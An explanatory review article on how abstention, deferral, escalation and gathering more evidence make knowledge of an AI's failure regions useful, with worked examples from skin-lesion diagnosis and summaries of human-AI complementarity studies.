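# Abstention, deferral and escalation: the actions that make knowledge of AI errors useful

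## The choices a person has when an AI gives an answer

When an AI system suggests an answer, the person working with it can usually either accept the answer or replace it with their own. In some workplaces, the system can also withhold its answer (abstention), software can send the case to a different decision-maker (deferral), and the person can pass the case to someone with more expertise or authority (escalation). These additional actions matter most to people who already know where their AI tends to fail, because that knowledge improves a decision only if a better alternative to the AI's answer is available.

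A general practitioner photographs a pink, slightly raised spot on a patient's arm, and an AI system for skin lesions labels it benign. The doctor knows that the system does badly on melanomas without pigment, and that a pink spot might be one, but reads such images no better than the system does. According to *Recent advances in dermoscopy*, these make up less than 2% of melanomas and can look like any of several harmless lesions. Most of the structures that identify a melanoma under magnification are pigmented, so a melanoma without pigment shows few of them. The doctor therefore has good reason to distrust the AI's answer but no better answer to replace it with.

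Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, invented a very similar case, and real measurements make it plausible. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to several hundred primary-care physicians and several hundred dermatologists. With up to three guesses per image, the primary-care physicians named the right disease 19% of the time and the dermatologists 38%, and both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin. AI systems also tend to do worse on dark skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled published tests of how well AI separates diseased from harmless lesions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82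 for darker skin. The two skin studies cover different diseases, and the AI that Groh and colleagues used was about equally accurate on all skin tones. The figures therefore show that doctors and AI can each be weak on the same kind of patient, but not how often they are weak on the same image.

### How users learn where an AI fails

The doctor in the example has error knowledge, which means they can tell, before the outcome is known, that a case falls in a failure region. A failure region is a describable group of cases on which the AI is much less accurate than usual. Researchers choose how much less accurate the AI must be for a group to count. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for failure regions among exam questions and school mathematics problems, and counted any group where a language model got at least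 a third of the answers wrong. By that standard, the AI can be right on up to two thirds of the cases in a failure region. A user with error knowledge therefore has reason to be wary of the whole group, but cannot pick out the wrong answers inside it.

Some of this knowledge comes from ordinary use, and researchers have tried several ways of teaching it. One is to have people work through examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), crowdworkers answered selected questions about text passages, saw after each one how they and the AI had done, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. About half of them correctly worked out where the AI failed. Written rules save users from having to work this out themselves. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues,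 2023), an algorithm searches past decisions for groups of cases where people should have relied on the AI more, or less, and a language model describes each group. Developers can also state what they found in testing, for instance that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), participants saw such statements next to the cases they applied to. Many systems also attach a confidence score to each answer, and a low score marks a case as doubtful even when nobody can describe the group it belongs to.

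In Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 framework, the user can ignore the AI, use its answer as it stands, or work out an answer together with it. The user makes the decision in all three cases. Cabrera and colleagues note that the benefit of their descriptions depends on whether people can correct an output once they know it is wrong. Stringham and colleagues raise the same problem for language models, since a person may correctly judge that the model should not answer a question and still be unable to answer it themselves.

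### Six possible actions

Nearly every AI tool lets a person accept or override its answer. Four other actions can send the case elsewhere or keep it open.

| Action | Who starts it | Who decides afterwards | The case in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The user | The user, who adopts the AI's answer | Closes at once |
| Override | The user | The user, who substitutes their own answer | Closes at once |
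| Abstention | The system, under a rule its designers chose | Whoever the workflow names, if it names anyone | Stays open with no answer from the AI |
| Deferral | A router, meaning the rule or model that decides who answers each case | The person or model that receives the case | Joins the receiver's queue |
| Escalation | The frontline user, meaning the person who meets the case first and works with the AI on it | Someone with more expertise or authority | Waits for that person, often in the frontline user's care |
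| Gathering more information | Usually the user | Usually the same user, with new evidence | Stays open until the evidence arrives |

When an AI abstains, its part in the case ends but the case stays open. If the screen shows "no assessment" instead of "benign", the patient still has a pink spot and the doctor still has to do something about it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two grounds for withholding an answer, neither of which depends on who will handle the case next. Either the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, or the case differs too much from anything in the training data. A melanoma without pigment could meet both conditions because it is rare and easy to mistake for something harmless.

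Somebody has to decide separately what happens to a doubtful case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies systems that rank things, such as products to recommend or patients in a queue. In these systems, a doubtful case can fall back on a default or go to a person for review. A shop can show its bestsellers when the software has no good guess about a customer, with little harm. But a clinic would be reckless to treat "no assessment" as "benign". If the clinic has no other arrangement, the case either waits or goes back to the general practitioner, who was weak at reading such cases to begin with.

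In deferral, a router sends a case to a specific expert, which can be a person or a model, and the expert's answer is the one that counts. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar example from online content moderation, in which a model handles posts that plainly break the rules and ambiguous posts go to a human moderator, who can take cultural context into account. A good router compares the AI with the expert and picks the one more likely to be right. In the case of the pink spot, if the general practitioner is even worse than the AI at identifying this kind of melanoma, the AI should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own example. Deferral would help the patient more if the router could send the case to a dermatologist.

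(The vocabulary is not uniform. The 2021 paper on teaching "when to defer" uses the verb for a person who lets the AI answer, which in the table above is accepting.)

The frontline user starts an escalation, so it can work even when the software has not flagged any uncertainty. But the user has to notice the case and have a way to pass it to someone better placed to judge it. General practitioners can refer patients to a specialist. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians said they would send the patient to a dermatologist in 28% of cases. The dermatologists were twice as accurate as they were, so a referral improves the odds. The dermatologists' accuracy was still only 38%, but they were working from a photograph, and a specialist who can examine the patient has far more information. The patient has to wait for an appointment, and the general practitioner has to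 judge how long that wait can safely be.

The doctor can also try to learn more before anyone decides. According to *Recent advances in dermoscopy*, the only safe strategy for raised lesions is to cut out any that nobody can confidently call benign. A laboratory can then examine the tissue, so the diagnosis no longer depends on the doctor's poor eye for raised melanomas. Similarly, in an example from Madras and colleagues, the doctor who receives the case can run extra tests whose results the model doesn't have. But asking for more evidence is partly a skill. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists would have ordered a biopsy in 28% of cases and primary-care physicians in only 7%.

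One case can involve several of these actions. For example, the AI abstains, the general practitioner escalates the case to a dermatologist, the dermatologist orders a biopsy, and someone who was not involved at the start makes the decision a few weeks later.

### Where abstention and deferral come from

The formal study of abstention began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a recogniser for characters damaged by poor printing or by noise in the reading device. It had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for input it should not try to identify. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how errors and rejections trade off in the best possible system of this kind. Chow's rule, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states it, is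 to reject a case when even the most probable answer is not probable enough. Researchers still call this a reject option, and "selective prediction" and "selective classification" are later names for much the same idea. Interest revived as machine learning spread into medicine and engineering, where a wrong answer can do serious damage.

Learning to defer is much newer. Madras and colleagues noted that the usual training method for a reject option applies the same penalty to every rejection, as if whoever took over were equally good on every case. They replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the actual decision-maker incurs on each case. If that decision-maker is equally good on every case, the two methods can be made equivalent. They think this is rare in practice, and that a model that hands over some of its cases should learn which ones the other party handles well.

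### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Systems that abstain commonly decide by a confidence score, which is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If the skin system reports 90% confidence on each of 100 photographs, it should be right on about 90 of them. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of the cases, and the choice of grouping can matter a great deal. Suppose that 80 of the photographs show pigmented lesions and the system is right on 78, while 20 show lesions without pigment and it is right on 12. The score is perfectly calibrated over all 100 photographs, but on the lesions without pigment the system is right only 60% of the time, and its confidence is still 90%. A doctor who knows about this failure region has information that the score does not contain.

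Once each answer has a score, designers can set a threshold and have the system give only the answers that score at or above it. In Doku's notation, c(X) is the confidence on a case and t is the threshold.

- **Coverage** is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer, P(c(X) ≥ t). If it answers 800 photographs out of 1,000, coverage is 80%. (Stringham and colleagues use the same word for something else, the share of an AI's errors that fall in a given group.)
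- **Selective risk** is the error rate on the cases the system does answer, P(wrong | c(X) ≥ t). If 40 of those 800 answers are wrong, selective risk is 5%.

Neither number covers what happens to the other 200 photographs. Suppose the system would have got 60 of them wrong if it had answered, making 100 errors in all, or 10%. Abstaining then halves its error rate to 5% on the photographs it does answer. But if the 200 photographs go to a general practitioner who is right on half of them, the doctor makes 100 errors. Added to the system's 40, that makes 140, more than if the system had answered everything. Abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if the doctor is right on more than 140 of the 200, or 70%.

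## When knowing an AI's weak spots can change a decision

The general practitioner with the pink spot had reason to distrust the AI but no better answer to give. Decision theory explains why such knowledge does not help. Information has value only if it changes which available action is best.

To put a number on error knowledge, compare two users. One has no error knowledge and has to follow a single policy, such as accepting every answer. The other can tell which group each case belongs to, and picks the best action for each group. The value of error knowledge is the difference between their expected accuracies:

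V = Σᵣ p(r) · maxₐ acc(a, r) − maxₐ Σᵣ p(r) · acc(a, r)

Here r is a group of cases, p(r) is its share of all cases, a is an action, and acc(a, r) is how often that action gives the right answer in that group. V is never negative, because a user who knows where the AI errs can always ignore that knowledge and follow the single policy. V is zero whenever the same action is at least as good as the others in every group.

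### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI, its user and a specialist have these accuracies:

| | AI | User | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary cases | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 200 cases in a failure region | 60% | 55% | 90% |

If the user accepts every answer, 760 ordinary cases and 120 cases in the failure region come out right, for a total of 880. Overriding every answer gives 680 + 110 = 790, so accepting is the best single policy. Suppose the user then learns exactly which 200 cases lie in the failure region. Overriding the AI there would give 110 right answers instead of 120, so the user still accepts every answer and the total stays at 880, even though the user now knows that the AI is wrong on 40% of these cases.

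Next, suppose the user has 200 specialist consultations but doesn't know where the AI tends to fail. If the user spreads them at random, about 160 go to ordinary cases, where the specialist is no better than the AI. The other 40 go to the failure region, where the specialist gets 36 right and the AI would have got 24. The total rises by 12, to 892. A user who also knows where the AI tends to fail sends all 200 cases in the failure region to the specialist, who gets 180 right where the AI would have got 120. That brings the total to 940.

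| Right answers out of 1,000 | Accept or override only | With 200 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Without error knowledge | 880 | 892 |
| With error knowledge | 880 | 940 |

The same knowledge therefore adds 48 right answers for a user who can also consult the specialist, but none for a user who can only accept or override. It helps because the specialist can see only 200 of the 1,000 cases, so the user has to choose which ones to send. If the specialist could see all 1,000, the user could send every case and get 940 right without knowing anything about the AI's errors.

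A more accurate user can benefit from knowing where the AI fails even without a specialist. If the user is right on 75% of cases in the failure region, overriding the AI there gives 150 right answers instead of 120 and raises the total from 880 to 910. The user still needs to know where the region is, because overriding the AI everywhere would give only 830. Overriding in the region helps only if the user's accuracy there is above 60%, the AI's own accuracy, and each percentage point above that adds two right answers. A user's overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether they meet this threshold, since most cases fall outside the region.

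The formula is a simplified version of one in statistical decision theory. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees each case together with the human's and the AI's recommendations, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. They compare this with always following whichever of the two is better overall, and call the difference the "value of rational complementation". A user who knows only which group a case belongs to has less information than the ideal decision-maker, so V for accepting and overriding can never exceed this value. Guo and colleagues also say that people can fall short of the ideal in two ways, either by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. Knowing where the AI makes errors mainly helps with the second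 problem.

### Opportunity and risk

The accuracies in the example leave open whether the user and the AI go wrong on the same cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer among three human raters and compared it with the answer of Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

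| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **Human wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The opportunity is the share of all cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share in which the AI is right and the human is wrong. Switching to the human's answer on every question corrects all the errors counted in the opportunity but introduces all those counted in the risk. In this study, that lowers accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to the humans' 62.5%.

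A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either the human or the AI had it, and would reach 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%. Its gain over the better single source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Here the AI alone already gets the 49.8% that both sources get right and the 15.5% that make up the risk, so the router can add only the 12.7% opportunity. If the opportunity were 40% and the risk 2%, the human alone would be far ahead of the AI, and a perfect router would improve on the human by only two points.

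Shared errors reduce both numbers. If the raters and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or about 21.7%. They were wrong together about nine percentage points more often than chance would predict, which reduced the opportunity by the same amount. Two AI models shared even more of their errors. Shi and colleagues put the correlation at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and at 0.41 between the humans and a model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A human was therefore a more useful second opinion than another AI, at least on these questions.

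In the 1,000-case example, the user is right on 55% of the failure region and the AI on 60%. Depending on how their errors overlap, the user could be right where the AI is wrong on anywhere from 0 to 80 of the region's 200 cases. If the errors are independent, a user who always overrides the AI there would correct it on 44 cases and replace a correct answer with a wrong one on 54. That is a net loss of 10, so knowing the region adds nothing by itself. But a user who could also tell which of their own answers to trust inside the region could gain as many as 44.

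Picking out those cases is hard. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after the fact, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The confidence scores didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the level of agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%.

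People who see the AI's answer and then decide for themselves face the same problem. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when such a team outperforms both of its members. If the team never rejects an answer on which the human and the AI agree, it outperforms both exactly when the human is right in most of the disagreements it settles in the human's favor and the AI is right in most of those it settles in the AI's favor.

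They checked this against seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In only three studies were the final decisions more accurate than both the doctors' initial diagnoses and the AI's. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own reading over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone, even though they were initially right on 73% of the readings where the AI was wrong. In a study of bowel lesions, specialists who kept their own view were right 79% of the time. The specialists' final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% initially and 73% for the AI alone.

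### Users who are weaker on average

Someone who is less accurate than an AI overall can still have information that the AI lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe a way to find the cases where this happens. They sort cases into groups within which no model in a given class can predict much about which cases will turn out positive. Then they check whether a human expert's answers still correlate with the outcome inside each group. If they do, the expert is using something that the models miss. For example, a doctor might have examined the patient, while the models had only the X-ray.

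Alur and colleagues prove that predicting from the expert's answer within such a group gives a smaller squared error than any model in the class, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. The more closely the expert's answers follow the outcome, the larger the improvement. In a test on chest X-rays, the radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve predictions for an identifiable group of nearly 30% of patients. Because the grouping uses only information available beforehand, a clinic could in principle identify these patients before making a decision.

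That is an exception to the idea that the weaker party should always defer to the stronger one. It can also make human advice look more useful than it is, because a better prediction does not always lead to a different decision.

### Boundary regret

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proposes measuring how a human opinion changes the decision itself. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a disease at 30%, and the clinic must decide whether to treat the patient. A radiologist's opinion would either raise the chance to 60% or lower it to 10%. These figures are consistent only if the opinion raises the chance 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

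Say that a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With only the AI's 30% to go on, the clinic should leave the patient alone, which earns 0.7 on average. A negative opinion supports that choice and changes nothing. After a positive opinion, treating earns 0.6 and leaving the patient alone earns 0.4, so a clinic that kept to its original choice would lose 0.2. This loss is the boundary regret: the cost of keeping the action that was best on the AI's belief alone, after the human's opinion has come in. In symbols,

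BR(x, h) = V(bₓ,ₕ) − r(aₓ) · bₓ,ₕ

where bₓ,ₕ is the belief about case x after hearing opinion h, V(bₓ,ₕ) is what the best action would then earn, aₓ is the action chosen on the AI's belief alone, and the last term is what that action would earn under the new belief. (This V is the value of the best action, and not the V for error knowledge above.)

Shah and colleagues prove that the value of asking for the opinion equals the average boundary regret, which in the example is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The proof uses the fact that the possible new beliefs always average out to the old one, as 60% and 10% average out to 30% here. An action that the clinic takes regardless of the opinion therefore yields the same on average whether or not it asks. For example, leaving every patient alone yields 0.7 either way. Any improvement must come from cases where the opinion makes another action better, and boundary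 regret measures that improvement. An opinion that never moves the belief across the boundary between two actions therefore has no value for the decision, however much it improves the prediction. The authors checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

Where that boundary lies depends on what the clinic stands to gain or lose. Changing the rewards changes the value of the radiologist's opinion, with everything else in the example held fixed:

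| Reward for a correct decision | Treat if the chance exceeds | Best action at 30% | Value of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a sick patient, 1 for a healthy one | 1/2 | Leave alone | 0.08 |
| 5 for a sick patient, 1 for a healthy one | 1/6 | Treat | 0.24 |
| 1 for a sick patient, 5 for a healthy one | 5/6 | Leave alone | 0 |

In the last row, even a positive opinion leaves the chance at 60%, well short of the 83% at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

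Shah and colleagues tested the same three sets of rewards on real chest X-rays. They paired an existing AI classifier with five radiologists, each of whom had judged 500 images for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. The readers' judgements improved the AI's predictions substantially. With equal rewards, those judgements had some value for the decision in all 25 combinations, and the value tended to be higher on cases where the reader improved the predictions more. With the threshold at 5/6, the same judgements had value in only 7 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and AI disagreed most, the reader's opinion would not have changed the decision 97% of the time.

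Knowing an AI's weak spots matters when a clinic has to choose which cases a person should review. With equal rewards and enough time to review a fifth of the images, choosing them at random raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. Choosing the images where the radiologist was expected to add the most information raised it by 9.2 points, and choosing by expected boundary regret raised it by 16.4. Most of the advantage over random choice is available without modelling the radiologist, since choosing the images closest to the treatment threshold raised accuracy by 14.4 points. All these gains probably overstate how much the radiologists help, because the "correct" answer for each image was the majority view of four other radiologists.

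The choice of images also depends heavily on the rewards. Two rankings of the same images, one with equal rewards and one with missed disease counting five times as much, had no images in common in their top fifth. Defining a failure region by how often the AI is wrong means assuming equal rewards. When a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the region with the most errors may be the wrong place to spend a specialist's time.

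The method needs good estimates of what the AI and the reader know. When Shah and colleagues skewed the AI's beliefs by a fixed amount in one simulation, the method then gave a positive value in about half of the cases that had none. They also assume that the list of possible actions is fixed, but adding an action can create a new boundary. In the 1,000-case example, learning that a case lies in the failure region lowers the chance that the AI is right from 88% to 60%. Overriding the AI is still not worthwhile, because the user is right only 55% of the time, but the specialist's 90% is enough of an improvement to justify a consultation.

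### Combining two weak opinions

So far the user has had to choose one source's answer. Combining two answers sometimes works better, even when neither is good enough to act on alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. A clinic that treats only patients whose chance of disease is above 50% would therefore need both to flag a patient before treating.

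An experiment suggests this can happen in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on cases where an AI had low confidence, people and the AI were about equally accurate when each worked alone. By the formula at the start of this section, a user who can only accept or override the AI's answer gains nothing from knowing about such cases. But all three ways the researchers tried of combining human and AI did better than either alone, with the odds of a right answer 2.6 to 2.8 times as high.

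A team that sees only its two sources' answers often cannot outperform the better source. On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the team has a choice to make only when the sources disagree. The best fixed rule is then to side with the more accurate source, which makes the team exactly as accurate as that source alone. To do better, the team needs something that distinguishes one disagreement from another, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that even confidence stops helping once the two sources' errors are correlated strongly enough, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. They give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and learned the same shortcuts. Their formula for the cut-off is exact only for sources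 that are barely better than chance, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscientists and language models to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The models were more accurate, but adding a human's answer, weighted by confidence, improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer helped reliably. In a second task, with distorted photographs, the ratings made no difference to teams of humans and machines. The language models were from the Llama 2 family, which is weak by current standards. The researchers avoided the strongest models available because a human can add little to a vastly better model.

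Combining human and model judgments can work even when only one side reports its confidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a method that needs only a label from the human. It combines that label with the model's probabilities, using a record of which categories people tend to confuse. On one set of photographs, the error rate was 4.62% for humans, 6.10% for the model and 2.85% for the combination.

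Even perfectly calibrated confidence does not guarantee a gain on its own. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any method of combining perfectly calibrated sources that can never do worse than the least accurate one must almost always follow the same source. It can depart from that source only when another is completely certain. To do better safely, a team has to know how the sources perform relative to each other. A record of how often the user and the AI are each right in a particular failure region provides some of that knowledge.

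### When the human and the AI know the same things

Whether two opinions are worth combining depends on how much evidence they share. Amin and colleagues picture the evidence as a large pool of small clues, from which the human and the AI each draw some. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. When λ is 0, all of the AI's clues are new to the human, and when λ is 1, none are. The human benefits from the AI's marginal value, which is how much better the best possible decision is with both sets of clues than with the human's alone. An AI can score well on its own but have almost no marginal value for an expert who reads the same image in the same way.

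People also misuse evidence they share with an AI. Amin and colleagues model someone who treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own, and so counts the shared clues twice. The benefit of having the AI is its marginal value minus a penalty for this mistake. If less than half of the AI's clues are shared, the person is always better off with the AI. If more than half are shared, the AI helps only above a certain strength, and a weaker one makes the person's decisions worse.

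The AI can also be too strong for the combination to help, because it then does better alone than through a person who doesn't allow correctly for the clues they share. Suppose the person's own clues are as informative as everything known beforehand, and two thirds of the AI's clues are shared with the person. The two together then beat either alone only if the AI's information is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's. If more than three quarters of the AI's clues are shared, the combination is never best, however strong the AI is. But a person who allows correctly for the overlap always benefits from an AI that has any new clues, and always improves on the AI alone if they have any clues it lacks.

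Real users can fall well short of that ideal. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares how much of the information useful for a decision is contained in people's and AI systems' answers. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of it, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. The decisions of people who could see the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the AI. People and the AI had relied on different features of the material, so there was something to gain from combining their answers, but most of that gain went unrealized.

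In the model by Amin and colleagues, improving the AI does not reduce the overlap as long as it draws on the same kinds of data, because it picks up new and already-known clues in roughly constant proportions. The overlap changes when one side gets a different kind of evidence, for instance when a dermatologist examines the patient with the pink spot instead of the photograph the AI uses.

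## How accurate people are on the cases an AI gets wrong

Few experiments compare people with an AI on the kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, though that comparison determines whether overriding it is worthwhile. Several come close, and they point to three problems. People are often weak on the same cases as the AI. Where people are stronger, the system that routes cases between them and the AI may not be able to identify those cases. People who would have been right on their own can also go wrong after seeing the AI's answer. These problems need different remedies, because a better expert doesn't help if the router can't identify which cases to send them, and hiding the AI's answer doesn't help a user who had no better answer of their own.

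### Teaching people where the AI fails

Mozannar and colleagues tested their 2023 lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and said whether each contained a traffic light. An image-recognition model gave an answer, with a confidence score and a box around anything it identified as a traffic light. Working alone, people were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People who saw the AI's answers but had no lessons scored 77.2%. Another group, which first had lessons on the kinds of image where earlier participants had relied on the AI too much or too little, scored 82.6%.

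The second task used exam questions from 14 subjects, including five in which ChatGPT was unusually accurate and five in which it was unusually inaccurate. Here the lessons made no difference. People using ChatGPT scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. ChatGPT alone scored 72.9%, and people alone scored 52.8%. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the wide gap in accuracy between people and the AI, and to ChatGPT's convincing explanations.

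If people knew less than ChatGPT even in its worst subjects, they had nothing to gain by overriding it. If they knew more but found its explanations persuasive, hiding the explanations might have helped. To tell which of these possibilities is right, we would need to know how accurate people were in each failure region. The lessons gave participants these figures, but the paper reports only overall averages, and its appendix describes the regions without giving people's accuracy in them.

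The success with traffic lights is hard to interpret too. One region's description, "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", fits most photographs taken from a car. People who practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than people who had no lessons, but the paper does not test whether the full lessons were better than practice alone.

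Mozannar and colleagues also tested showing a recommendation, such as to ignore the AI, next to the questions it applied to, without giving people the lessons. Accuracy on the exam questions was 69.8%, about five points lower than with no recommendation. The drop could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. It is also consistent with the warnings leading people to reject the AI's answer for a worse one of their own.

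Cabrera and colleagues had more control over the AI's errors because they invented them. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, on 2 of 5 in one failure region and on 1 of 5 in another. Some participants had no AI, some saw its answers, and some also saw a warning on items from the failure regions, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of that type.

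People working alone were right on 56% of the hotel reviews, barely better than guessing. The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they applied to. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Reversing the AI's answers in both failure regions and accepting them everywhere else would have given 26 right answers out of 30, compared with 22 for the AI alone, without any skill at spotting fake reviews. This works because a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on one in five, the opposite answer is right on four in five. Reversing helps only on yes-or-no questions where the AI is wrong more than half the time. In a region where it is still right 60% of the time, as in the earlier 1,000-case example, reversing its answers lowers accuracy.

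The warnings seem to have helped in a different way, by making people more willing to accept the AI's answers on ordinary items. On ordinary hotel reviews, people who saw only the AI's answers were about 13 percentage points more accurate than people with no AI, and those who also saw the warnings were about 20 points more accurate than people with no AI. Cabrera and colleagues regard this as the more consistent of the warnings' two effects. The evidence is tentative, since each group had about 25 people and the paper reports no significant difference between the two gains.

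The effect is plausible, however, and requires neither a specialist nor an extra action. The calculation of the value of error knowledge assumed that the user already follows the best single policy, but real users may not. Suppose the user in the 1,000-case example distrusts the AI and overrides it on 200 of the 800 ordinary cases, chosen more or less at random. The AI is right on 95% of these and the user on 85%, so overriding it loses about 20 right answers. A user who learns that the AI's failures mostly fall outside the 800 ordinary cases can stop overriding it on the ordinary ones and get those 20 answers back.

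### People often fail on the same cases

The 2026 study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with about 420 crowdworkers on reading comprehension, science questions, fact-finding, puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. Over 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and individual people 43.5%. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 37.7%, but people's accuracy also fell, to 28.4%.

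These 122 questions are a failure region for the AI, but accepting its answers is still the best policy there. That gives 46 right answers, compared with about 35 from one person and 43 from a majority vote of three people.

Accuracy varied widely by task. On 20 low-confidence questions that called for searching the web, the majority vote was right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. On 16 questions about long stories, the AI was right 62.5% of the time and the majority vote 37.5%. On 11 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, neither got any right. These groups are too small for precise estimates, but they suggest that different kinds of low-confidence cases call for different actions. Passing the academic questions to another crowdworker would have been as useless as accepting the AI's answers, though the researchers note that subject experts might have done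 much better.

Shi and colleagues used more questions and stronger models. The three raters together were right 76% of the time when Sonnet was right and 36.7% of the time when it was wrong. Asking the three people instead would therefore still have produced a wrong answer on nearly two thirds of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

The 36.7% is higher than the AI's score on those questions only because the AI, by definition, scores zero on questions it got wrong. Nobody knows in advance which questions those are, so the 36.7% is not a reason to override the AI.

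### Routers miss the cases where people are right

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a router that perfectly chose between them for each question could have added nearly nine points to the AI's accuracy. The best router tested added 0.4 points, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true gain could well be zero. The routers sent between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI.

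On the 122 low-confidence questions, there was more to gain from choosing between the AI and the majority vote. A perfect choice would have been right 53.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The best threshold rule reached 41.8%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the AI. For individual answers, combining human and AI greatly raised the odds of a right answer in the study's statistical model, but raw accuracy was only between 39% and 40%.

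A model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Researchers tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Even the best measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Rescaling these scores cannot fix the problem, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong. On a broader set of questions, the best measure ranked the right answer higher 81% of the time.

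Even when a model's uncertainty is real, a person will not necessarily do better. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and looked at questions on which no more than three of the answers agreed. When Sonnet was this inconsistent and disagreed with the raters about the answer, the raters were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 on questions about cultural knowledge, but on reasoning puzzles the raters were right 11 times and Sonnet 17. Sending every uncertain case to a person would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

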